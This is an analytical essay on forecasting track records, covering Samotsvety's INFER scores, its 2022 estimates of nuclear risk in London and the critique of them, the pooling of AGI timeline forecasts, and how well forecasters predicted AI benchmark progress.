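| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

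### How INFER's score works

INFER scores forecasters relative to the crowd, so someone who always agrees with the crowd scores zero. If the crowd says 60%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the crowd's Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale is 0.32 and the forecaster's is 0.08, which gives the forecaster a relative score of −0.24. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's relative score is +0.56.

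The leaderboard adds up these scores, and INFER lets people skip any question, so forecasters who are better than the crowd can improve their totals by answering more questions. Beating the crowd by 0.05 on 60 questions gives −3.0, while beating it by 0.10 on ten questions gives only −1.0. Samotsvety's total of −3.259 therefore can't show how much more accurate than the crowd it was on a typical question. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive, the four scores on one forecaster's page run from −0.074 to 0.049. Even with the best of those scores on every question, a team would need about 44 questions to reach −3.259, so the result probably reflects both skill and a lot of work.

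The comparison with other teams has the same weakness. Molly Hickman, another member of Samotsvety, scored −1.624 on her own in 2021, well ahead of the second-best team's −0.889. The rival teams either weren't very good or answered few questions, and the same goes for INFER's paid Pros.

Sempere has criticised the scoring system his team won under. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the rule used by INFER and other platforms from the same developer is not proper, and that forecasters can gain a lot by entering a probability much higher than they believe. This can happen when a question closes early. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the software calculates a Brier score for each day and averages them. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 100 days, is equally likely to happen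 on any of them, and closes the question when it does. The first day's forecast makes up only a hundredth of the average if the event never happens, but all of it if the event happens that day. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% then gets the best expected score by entering 56% on the first day.

Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that proper scores encourage honesty when forecasters are paid according to their scores. Most real contests rank forecasters instead, so someone who only cares about coming first may do better by taking risks. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, argue that existing measures give too little credit for making good forecasts early.

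Even so, Samotsvety's results are unlikely to be a lucky streak. A team that took first place in 2020 by gambling would probably have fallen back in 2021, but Samotsvety won by a larger margin that year.

### Who earned the record

The group published this record itself. INFER's leaderboards required a login, so Samotsvety's page has a screenshot of the 2021 results. The page lists the three members as finishing fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020, but its profile of Lifland puts him first that season. Questions that resolved late may have changed the rankings.

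Eight people contributed to one of Samotsvety's AI forecasts and eleven to another, so most of those forecasters weren't on the three-person team that won at INFER. The newer members have their own records. Of the 16 forecasters whose profiles the group has published, 12 give both their Brier score from Good Judgment Open and the median score. Their scores range from 63% to 82% of the median and average 73%. Most members joined because they had strong records, though, so some of that lead is probably luck.

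Samotsvety also reached fourth place on a small prediction market, Insight Prediction, and acknowledges that this came from one large bet on Russia invading Ukraine. Lifland said he gave the invasion a 45% chance a few weeks beforehand, when superforecasters gave it 16%. His forecast was better, but it is a single example he chose after the fact, and he added that Metaculus's forecast was about the same as his.

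INFER's questions also had short deadlines. One was whether China would launch more orbital rockets than the US in January 2023. Two annual seasons mostly test forecasts that resolve within 12 months and include very few events as rare as a nuclear war.

### The March 2022 forecast for London

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and some people in the effective altruism movement wondered whether to leave large cities. Between 6 and 10 March, five members of Samotsvety and three other forecasters estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. Samotsvety broke the question into four steps:

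1. NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war that kills at least one person: 0.067%.
2. A nuclear weapon then hits London: 18%.
3. Well-informed people fail to get out beforehand: 25%.
4. Someone still in London dies: 78%.

The first two steps imply a 0.012% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. Multiplying all four gives about 24 micromorts, the group's published figure. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. The group judged that the lost work and hassle of leaving would outweigh this, so it didn't recommend leaving.

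The estimate of 24 micromorts comes from the trimmed forecasts, which ranged from 7 to 61. Including the two extreme forecasts lowers the pooled figure to 3.1. One person's very low forecast also halved the estimate for the first step, from 0.067% to 0.034%.

Sempere gave the lowest forecast for the second step, about 5%, partly because he thought defences might intercept a missile. A commenter on the post pointed out that London has almost no missile defence, and Sempere raised his forecast to between 8% and 10%. The group's figure didn't change, because trimming had already removed his forecast. If the others had made the same mistake to a lesser degree, the correction would have affected the pooled forecast only if they revised their numbers too.

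Another commenter thought the risk of a nuclear exchange was 10 to 100 times higher. Samotsvety offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that no exchange would happen within the month, a good bet for anyone who put the chance of one below about 6%. The commenter treated the factor of 100 as an upper limit and asked about odds for a factor of 10 instead.

Lifland's own answer was more revealing. He put a 25% chance on the estimate being at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Someone replied that this implies an average risk of

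0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75

times the published figure. Lifland decided that he had been underconfident in the estimate, and cut the two chances to 10% and 0.5%. The multiplier is then about 2.4, or roughly 2 after allowing for errors in the other direction, as he did. Someone deciding whether to leave London should use that average, and a geometric mean of odds tends to fall below it when forecasters are this unsure of the right order of magnitude.

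### Scoblic's critique and the reply

On 26 March 2022 the nuclear strategy researcher J. Peter Scoblic critiqued Samotsvety's forecast in detail and estimated a risk about 15 times as high, in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
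| Weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed people don't get out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Someone still there dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |

Scoblic first objected that nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no history from which to take a base rate. He preferred to start with a conventional war between NATO and Russia, because there is a long record of the two sides coming close to one. He gave such a war a 5% chance of happening within a year, and a 25% chance of turning nuclear if it happened. Samotsvety had instead adjusted downwards from an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year, citing new ways to de-escalate a crisis. Scoblic found that the supporting link led to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. He thought the collapse of several arms control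 treaties had made the situation less stable.

Scoblic objected most strongly to the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between NATO and Russia would spare London. Strategists, however, have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could contain such a war. He considered 50% reasonable given how little evidence there is, then raised his estimate to 65%.

Yagudin and Sempere replied that being uncertain about an outcome doesn't automatically make its probability 50%. Someone with no idea which of four possible outcomes will happen should give each 25%. The four might be an isolated accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe and a wider war that reaches London. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Splitting "confined to Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country would make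 London look safer without adding any evidence. He was right, but his own 50% also depends on how the possibilities are divided.

The disagreement about evacuation was partly a misunderstanding. Scoblic had assumed that people would try to leave only after a nuclear war had begun elsewhere, while Samotsvety expected its readers to leave earlier. Using 25% instead of 70% lowers his total to about 130 micromorts. Samotsvety said this adjustment would bring his estimate within the range of its forecasters' estimates, but by these figures it would still be slightly above the highest one.

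The reply also addressed the choice of average. Luisa Rodríguez had obtained the 0.38% by taking the mean of probabilities across a collection of expert and superforecaster estimates. The geometric mean of odds for the same estimates is 0.13%, about a third as much. Yagudin and Sempere said that starting from a lower baseline should lead to a lower estimate, which could explain part of the gap. Scoblic agreed that it would lower his estimate a bit.

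That argument is weaker than it looks, because repooling the earlier estimates doesn't change Scoblic's 370 micromorts. He got that figure by multiplying his 5% and 25%, without using the 0.38%. The lower baseline also may not be better. According to Yagudin and Sempere, the superforecasters' estimates in Rodríguez's collection were about ten times lower than the experts'. If one of those groups is right and you can't tell which, the mean of probabilities is the right way to combine their estimates, as with the two camps on AI risk. Scoblic and Samotsvety differed most over whether a nuclear war would reach London, and pooling didn't cause that difference.

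### The October 2022 update

Seven forecasters made new estimates in October, when Ukrainian forces were advancing and Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons. This time Samotsvety published each forecaster's numbers, so readers can check the pooling.

| Step, each within a month of the last | Individual forecasts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8%, 7% | 5.3% |
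| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 15%, 9%, 0.13%, 0.001%, 1%, 30%, 5% | 2.5% |
| A weapon then hits London | 40%, 15%, 99.85%, 5%, 2%, 0.2%, 50% | 14% |

Multiplying the pooled steps gives 0.019%, up from 0.012% in March. The first version of the post showed a larger rise because of the pooling error mentioned earlier. A reader couldn't reproduce some of the figures, and Sempere found that he had left out the last estimate.

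The group acknowledged that the corrected result still depended heavily on each forecaster. Removing one person and repeating the calculation gives a result from 0.008% to 0.064%, depending on who is removed. The pooling rule matters even more. The right-hand column below uses the forecasters' direct answers to a separate question, the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in October.

| Rule | Three pooled steps multiplied | Direct forecasts |
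|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.011% | 0.020% |
| The same, trimmed | 0.019% | 0.066% |

The results in the first column differ by a factor of about 19, whereas for AGI by 2030 the same four rules gave results within half a percentage point of each other. The direct forecasts ranged from one in 100 million to 1%, and the single forecast of 1% accounts for about 70% of the mean.

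Sempere noted that the direct answer should probably have been lower than the product, because the three steps allow up to three months and the direct question covered only October. Instead, it was over three times higher. Sempere thought a gap that large was fairly normal for such small probabilities and trusted the product more.

A commenter on Samotsvety (2022) checked each person's answers for consistency. For four of the seven, the direct forecast was 8 to 48 times the product of their own probabilities for the three steps. Two of these four also implied that if the war spread beyond Ukraine within a year of the first nuclear strike, there was less than a 10% chance that it would do so in the first month. Those numbers don't look like the result of careful thought about how a nuclear war would develop. Samotsvety replied that this was a drawback of working quickly, like an emergency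 response team, and that dropping the highest and lowest answers dealt with the worst cases.

Trimming removed only some of the inconsistent answers. In the second step, it removed the forecast of 0.001% but kept one of 0.13% from one of the four people with inconsistent answers. If that forecast had also been removed, the pooled figure would be 5.2% instead of 2.5%. The three people whose answers passed all the commenter's checks gave higher forecasts overall. The geometric mean of odds for their direct answers is 0.18%, nearly ten times the published 0.019%. Three people are too few to give a reliable estimate, and their consistent answers could still be wrong. But the group could have run these checks before publishing and asked people to review their answers.

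Samotsvety's members disagreed about whether the change since March reflected badly on their earlier forecast. Sempere thought it suggested that he hadn't allowed enough for events he couldn't foresee. Others pointed out that the earlier forecast covered only one month, and that the war might have taken an unusually bad turn.

### Why the absence of a strike proves little

No nuclear weapon hit London in the month after the March forecast. This fits Samotsvety's 0.012%, but it fits Scoblic's estimate almost equally well. His first two steps imply a 0.068% chance of a strike that month. The probability of no strike was therefore 99.988% according to Samotsvety and 99.932% according to Scoblic, and the ratio between them is

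0.99988 / 0.99932 = 1.00056

Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give Samotsvety's a probability of 50.01%. If the monthly risks stayed the same, it would take about 4,100 months (more than 340 years) without a strike to make Samotsvety's forecast ten times as likely as Scoblic's. A strike would have been much stronger evidence, but it would still have favoured Scoblic's forecast by a factor of less than six.

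In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls scoring rules and wagers essentially useless for this question, although you can still judge the reasoning in hindsight. A group could in principle test its tiny probabilities, but it would need thousands of such forecasts to detect a tenfold underestimate. If events that it rates at 0.01% really happen 0.1% of the time, there is still a 5% chance that none of 3,000 independent ones will happen, and INFER's entire archive has only 298 scored questions.

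The forecasts for Ukraine are easier to score. In October 2022 the group gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there within a year. Russia didn't, so the group's Brier score was 0.027 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. The forecaster who said 0.5% got the best individual score, and a forecast of 0% would have scored even better. When only one outcome is scored, whoever was most confident in it gets the best score, whether or not they had good reason to be.

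### What would test the group better

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others across many questions. By that standard, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland are very probably skilled at forecasting politics and technology some months ahead. The evidence for the larger group is weaker, because its members earned most of their scores separately and before joining. The nuclear forecasts don't show that the group can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, since its members' answers in October often differed by more than that.

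If Samotsvety published its score on every INFER question, readers could see how many questions it answered, how large its typical lead was, and whether a few lucky results account for much of the total.

A new contest would be better still. Lifland has said he would like to see Samotsvety compete against superforecasters. Both teams would need to answer every question on the same day, so that neither gained from answering more questions or having fresher news, and an outside organisation should choose the questions and keep the scores. The questions could include early steps towards a catastrophe, such as a clash between NATO and Russian troops, which are likely enough that some of the outcomes would be informative. Asking for some probabilities in two different ways would also reveal inconsistent answers immediately, even on questions that may never resolve.

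## The AI timelines that small teams and panels have published

Samotsvety published AGI forecasts in September 2022 and January 2023. Both are more than three years old, but people still cite them, sometimes as if they were new. Other researchers have refitted and reweighted the January forecasts, so readers can see how much each choice changed the result.

### Two forecasts, four months apart

Three of the September questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Samotsvety made the January forecasts for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and was reviewing published timelines.

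The two sets used different definitions of AGI. In September, AGI meant roughly AI that transforms the world as much as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. In January, it meant a system that could pass the adversarial Turing test described earlier. The system would compete against people who answer general questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. It would pass if at least half the judges rated it as more human than at least a third of the people. With ten judges and three people, at least five judges would each have to rate it above at least one person.

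Either kind of AGI could arrive first. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it became economically valuable. A commenter on Samotsvety's post added that an AI could also pass the test and change little, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. Yagudin replied that the group had told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its exact wording. This avoids silly edge cases, but it means the eight forecasters may have had different events in mind.

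In September the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. In January it gave 30% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 82% by 2100. Each forecaster also named a median year, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, and these years averaged 2041.

Samotsvety described the September forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates the change. If the pooled log-odds rise steadily between 2030 and 2050, the January forecasts imply a chance of about 50% by late 2042, when the 20-year period in the September forecasts ends, which would mean the odds had roughly doubled in four months.

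The group gave several reasons. Its members had had more time to think, including about whether they mostly heard arguments from one side. They had used the latest AI systems and seen others build new products with them. Microsoft was also negotiating a large new investment in OpenAI. Finally, they now relied less on methods based on how long AI research has gone without producing AGI, and more on imagining year by year how progress might go and what might interrupt it.

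One of those older methods is Laplace's rule. After n years without success, it gives the chance of success in the next m years as

m / (n + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated from 1956, so 66 years had passed by 2022, and the chance of AGI in the next 20 years would be 20/87, or 23%. A more careful version, Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", starts from a lower chance of success and accounts for growing investment in research. Epoch lists its estimate as 11% by 2050. A forecaster who stops giving much weight to such methods can raise their forecast a lot without learning anything new about AI. Epoch thought this shift was a large factor in Samotsvety's shorter timelines.

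The new definition and a change in who took part may also have contributed, although Samotsvety says the two groups of forecasters were very similar. In September, one forecaster gave AGI only a 10% chance within 20 years. In January, nobody gave it less than 20% by 2030, so that person had either dropped out or at least doubled their forecast. The highest September forecast for 2100 was 80%, and three of the eight January forecasters exceeded it. Nobody answered under both definitions at the same time, so these causes can't be separated.

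The January figures also account for the risk that China blockades or invades Taiwan. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if neither happened, which would raise the probability from 30% to about 36%, but it was very unsure of this.

### Members from outside effective altruism

Samotsvety reports both the September results and Lifland's separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. The separate figures show how much the results depended on who answered.

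| Question | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |
| AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

The five gave higher chances of AGI and transformative AI this century than the full group did, but much lower chances that it would end badly. Their odds of a takeover were half those of the full group. The groups therefore seem to differ mainly about danger, and less about timing. If effective altruism had simply attracted people who expect a lot from AI, the five should have given lower chances on every question.

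The comparison rests on only five people, though, and if Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts here too, as he seems to have done throughout, the 14% comes from just three forecasts. Some of the five had become more involved in effective altruism after joining, and most of the group had read the same report on AI risk, so the comparison can't show what good forecasters with no connection to these circles would say. A superforecaster who commented on Samotsvety's September post thought the group was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment, but considered this less important than having well-calibrated people put in more effort.

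### Fitting a curve to each forecaster

David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review, combined the January forecasts differently. Each forecaster had given the probability of AGI by three fixed years, and the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution, a common curve for waiting times, to each person's six points. He then took the geometric mean of the odds across the eight curves.

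| Version of the January 2023 forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |
| Mean of probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Atkinson's fitted curves | 28% | 59% | 89% |
| Epoch's review | 28% | 60% | 89% |

Fitting curves changed the figure for 2100 by seven percentage points, much more than switching between the two averages did. The result, 89%, is higher than six of the eight individual forecasts. This is likely because a gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't fit the forecasts of the two people who thought AGI might never arrive.

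The fit is also poor at the near end. It puts the 10% date in 2024, but no forecaster put it before 2025. Some of their answers would be hard to match with any smooth curve. One person gave a 10% chance by 2028, 39% by 2030 and 50% by 2034, which makes AGI far more likely to arrive in the two years before 2030 than in the four years after. Epoch warns that its fitted curves will miss some of what people believe.

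The median year depends little on the method used to combine the forecasts. The fitted curves give a median of 2043. The average of the eight forecasters' median years is 2041, and the median of those years is 2038. Another commenter on the post suggested averaging the logarithms of the waiting times, because a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Counting from 2022, this gives 18 years, or 2040.

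### What the published intervals measure

In January, Samotsvety printed a "50% CI", an "80% CI" and a "95% CI" beside each average. The 95% interval for the median year runs from 2024 to 2059, but the same table gives a 37% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050 and an 18% chance that it won't have arrived by 2100. The interval therefore doesn't mean that AGI is 95% likely to arrive between those dates, though readers would naturally take it that way.

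The intervals only describe how much the forecasters disagreed. The eight median years have a mean of 2041.4 and a standard deviation of 9.0 years, and the group calculated the interval as

2041.4 ± 1.96 × 9.0

If all eight had said 2041, the interval would have shrunk to a single year, even if each thought AGI could easily come in 2030 or 2100. One person's answer of 2060 accounts for about 60% of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation falls to 5.3 years.

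The published 80% interval for the median year runs from 2030 to 2053, but the forecasters' own uncertainty was far larger. Even the most confident of them spread 80% of the probability over 50 years, from 2025 to 2075.

The clearest sign of a problem is that the interval for the 90% date starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast was made. The interval's centre, an average of 2164, is also misleading because it leaves out the two people who thought AGI might never come and so had no 90% date. If they are counted as later than everyone else, the median of the eight answers is 2225.

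None of these ranges reflects how unsure people were of their own judgement. In 2022, Lifland put the chance of an AI takeover at 35%, but he could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought and discussion. That range is nearly as wide as the one across all eleven members' forecasts.

### How the estimate spread

Epoch asked eight of its staff how likely each forecaster or group in its review was to be well calibrated on AI timelines, and turned their answers into weights.

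| Forecast | Average weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI researcher | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI risk | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| Survey of 738 AI researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% |

Individual staff gave Samotsvety weights from 0.24 to 0.55, and five of the eight gave it more weight than anything else on the list. Epoch explains that most of the staff knew the group and trusted it. Lifland, however, trusted his own group's combined forecast less than he trusted individual forecasters with great judgement who had spent a very long time on AI risk, such as Cotra.

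Samotsvety's large weight made little difference. Epoch pooled these five forecasts with a weighted geometric mean of odds and got 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Without Samotsvety, the same method gives 55% and 87%. Samotsvety's forecast was close to the one from Metaculus, where 314 people had answered, so someone who trusted Samotsvety because of its members' records would have got almost the same timeline from the public crowd. Lifland said he gave the crowd little weight because most of them hadn't studied the question.

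For timelines from explicit models, such as Davidson's, Epoch averaged the probabilities instead, because each model starts from different assumptions. This gave a 27% probability by 2050 and a median of 2089. Epoch warns that this result is even more sensitive to the pooling rule than to the weights.

Later accounts introduced errors. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes the 28% for 2030 from the fitted curves and calls the group "superforecasters", although only a few members had that status. It also says that Samotsvety used the same definition as Metaculus's main AGI question. The Metaculus question requires an AI to have robotic abilities, which Samotsvety's Turing test does not, so the two dates are for different achievements.

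A more serious mistake is the date in Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* (2026), which reports that Samotsvety updated its forecasts in January 2026. The averages it gives for eight forecasters, a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164, are from January 2023. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) repeats the wrong date.

Three years matter for a forecast like this, even before considering any news about AI. If the chance is 10% by the end of 2026 and 30% by 2030, and AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the chance by 2030 falls to

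(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 22%

A real update would also have to include everything the forecasters had learned about AI since then, which could easily outweigh this correction.

### Larger panels

Other groups of accurate forecasters gave very different answers at about the same time. Rose Hadshar and FRI describe the timeline questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Another was when an AI would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic Atari game.

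FRI also runs a continuing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

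Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* in 2020. The median forecast that year was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. More recently the median has barely moved. It was July 2032 in August 2025, April 2033 in February 2026, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved that March, and October 2032 on Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

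| Source and date | What counts as AGI | Who answered | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Transformation as profound as cheap AI replacing all labour would bring | 11 members | None | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | 8 members | None | 30% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 82% by 2100 |
| Tournament, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 27 to 32 superforecasters | None | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
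| The same question | The same | 12 to 15 experts | None | 3% by 2030, 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Tournament, October 2022 | Four-part test, including a Turing test | 32 to 34 superforecasters | None | Median 2060 |
| The same question | The same | 23 or 24 experts | None | Median 2046 |
| Tournament's follow-up survey, November 2022 to February 2023 | Cheap AI can replace all labour, or an equally profound transformation | 78 superforecasters | None | 13% by 2070 |
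| The same question | The same | 59 experts | None | 25% by 2070 |
| FRI panel, April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals | AI experts | AGI before 2100, which they rate 80% likely | Median 2050 |
| The same question | The same | Superforecasters | The same, also rated 80% likely | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four-part test, including robotics | About 1,900 users | None | Median October 2032 |

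At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in FRI's 2026 survey.

The 2050 and 2047 medians assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. They put the 75% date at 2065, again assuming AGI before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives 60% by 2065, so the unconditional 50% date would be around 2058. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians needn't give the median of the experts' individual unconditional forecasts. The condition makes much less difference to Metaculus's figure, since in August 2025 its forecasters gave only a 1.4% chance of AGI coming after 2199.

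Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters disagreed most about the near future. For 2030, Samotsvety's odds in January were about 42 times the superforecasters' odds of Bostrom's affirmation. The ratio falls to 6.6 for 2050 and 1.5 for 2100. The different definitions explain some of this gap, because Bostrom might take years to be convinced. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, in November 2022.

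The follow-up survey allows a fairer comparison because it used almost the same wording as the FTX Foundation's question. Samotsvety's September forecasts imply roughly 50% by 2070 if the log-odds rise steadily, while the 78 superforecasters said 13%. Their odds differed by a factor of about seven, even though the two groups answered nearly the same question within a few months of each other. Both groups have strong forecasting records, so we can't decide which to believe from those records alone. Samotsvety had spent weeks on AI risk, and its members may have joined in because they already found the subject important. The superforecasters answered without discussion or any reward for accuracy.

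There is also evidence that people answered the survey carelessly. The survey asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 3.8%, but the same people gave 3% for such a year by 2100, although a later deadline can't make the event less likely. The experts made the same mistake, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" brought to mind dramatic scenarios that people didn't think of when asked a plain question about growth.

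Forecasters also use each other's published timelines. In the tournament, some participants argued for deferring to Cotra and Metaculus, because Cotra had thought about the question for a long time and Metaculus had a good record. Others thought recent progress was a poor guide, since people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. If several groups move their forecasts towards Cotra's, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their forecasts independently.

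### Newer forecasts from small teams

There seems to be no newer pooled AGI forecast from a small team chosen for its forecasting record. The closest is from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland now works on timelines. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses three methods to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding. One of them extrapolates from how much AI already speeds up programmers. Each author chooses their own weights for the methods and gets a separate forecast.

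Those forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Samotsvety's 30% for 2030 had no such condition and included the possibility of events such as a war over Taiwan. Comparing the two would require estimating how likely a delay is and how long it would last.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots the medians of more than a dozen forecasters over time, without pooling them. During 2025, only one forecaster moved to an earlier date, while several, including Lifland, moved to later ones. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because they should already have made any change they can predict. It also admits that some of the forecasters' definitions match its own only loosely.

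Pooling the medians on that chart would give a result that mostly reflects who was included. FutureSearch could only include people who publish precise forecasts and update them, and such people probably pay more attention to AI than most good forecasters do. Many also read each other's work.

Short-term forecasts about AI would be easier to check. In January 2023, a commenter asked whether Samotsvety was making any. Yagudin said he had written down some loose expectations for the next generation of language models and had encouraged others in the group to do the same. He didn't plan to share his on the forum where the group had posted its timelines.

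## How forecasters did on AI questions that have resolved

Other groups did publish short-term forecasts about AI, and many of those have now resolved. The largest set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the outcomes with the forecasts.

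### The tournament's AI questions

The tournament had 169 participants. FRI counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters when it announced the accuracy results, but another FRI summary reverses the two numbers. The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

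Forecasters predicted the best scores an AI would reach by June 2025 on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

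| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvements in language models raised performance on all four, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and reasonable odds in the experts' favour are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, but that treats the outcomes as independent.

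The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect more progress in it, which made the experts more accurate on AI but not on hydrogen or carbon capture.

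The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions suited these methods because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

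Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. If accuracy was roughly normally distributed, the median would have ranked at about the 84th percentile of participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat simply extending the trend line.

### Short-term accuracy and views about 2100

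FRI also found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. FRI concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' results in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with their results in the next. If the tournament's accuracy scores were about as reliable, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and long-term views would show up as

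0.2 × √0.38 = 0.12

With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. Even a strong correlation would only show which view good short-term forecasters hold, and they could all be wrong about 2100.

The bigger problem is that people with opposite views of the long term mostly agreed about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that the most and least worried participants had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who give the same probability get the same score whatever happens, so adding more questions of this kind doesn't help show which of them forecasts better.

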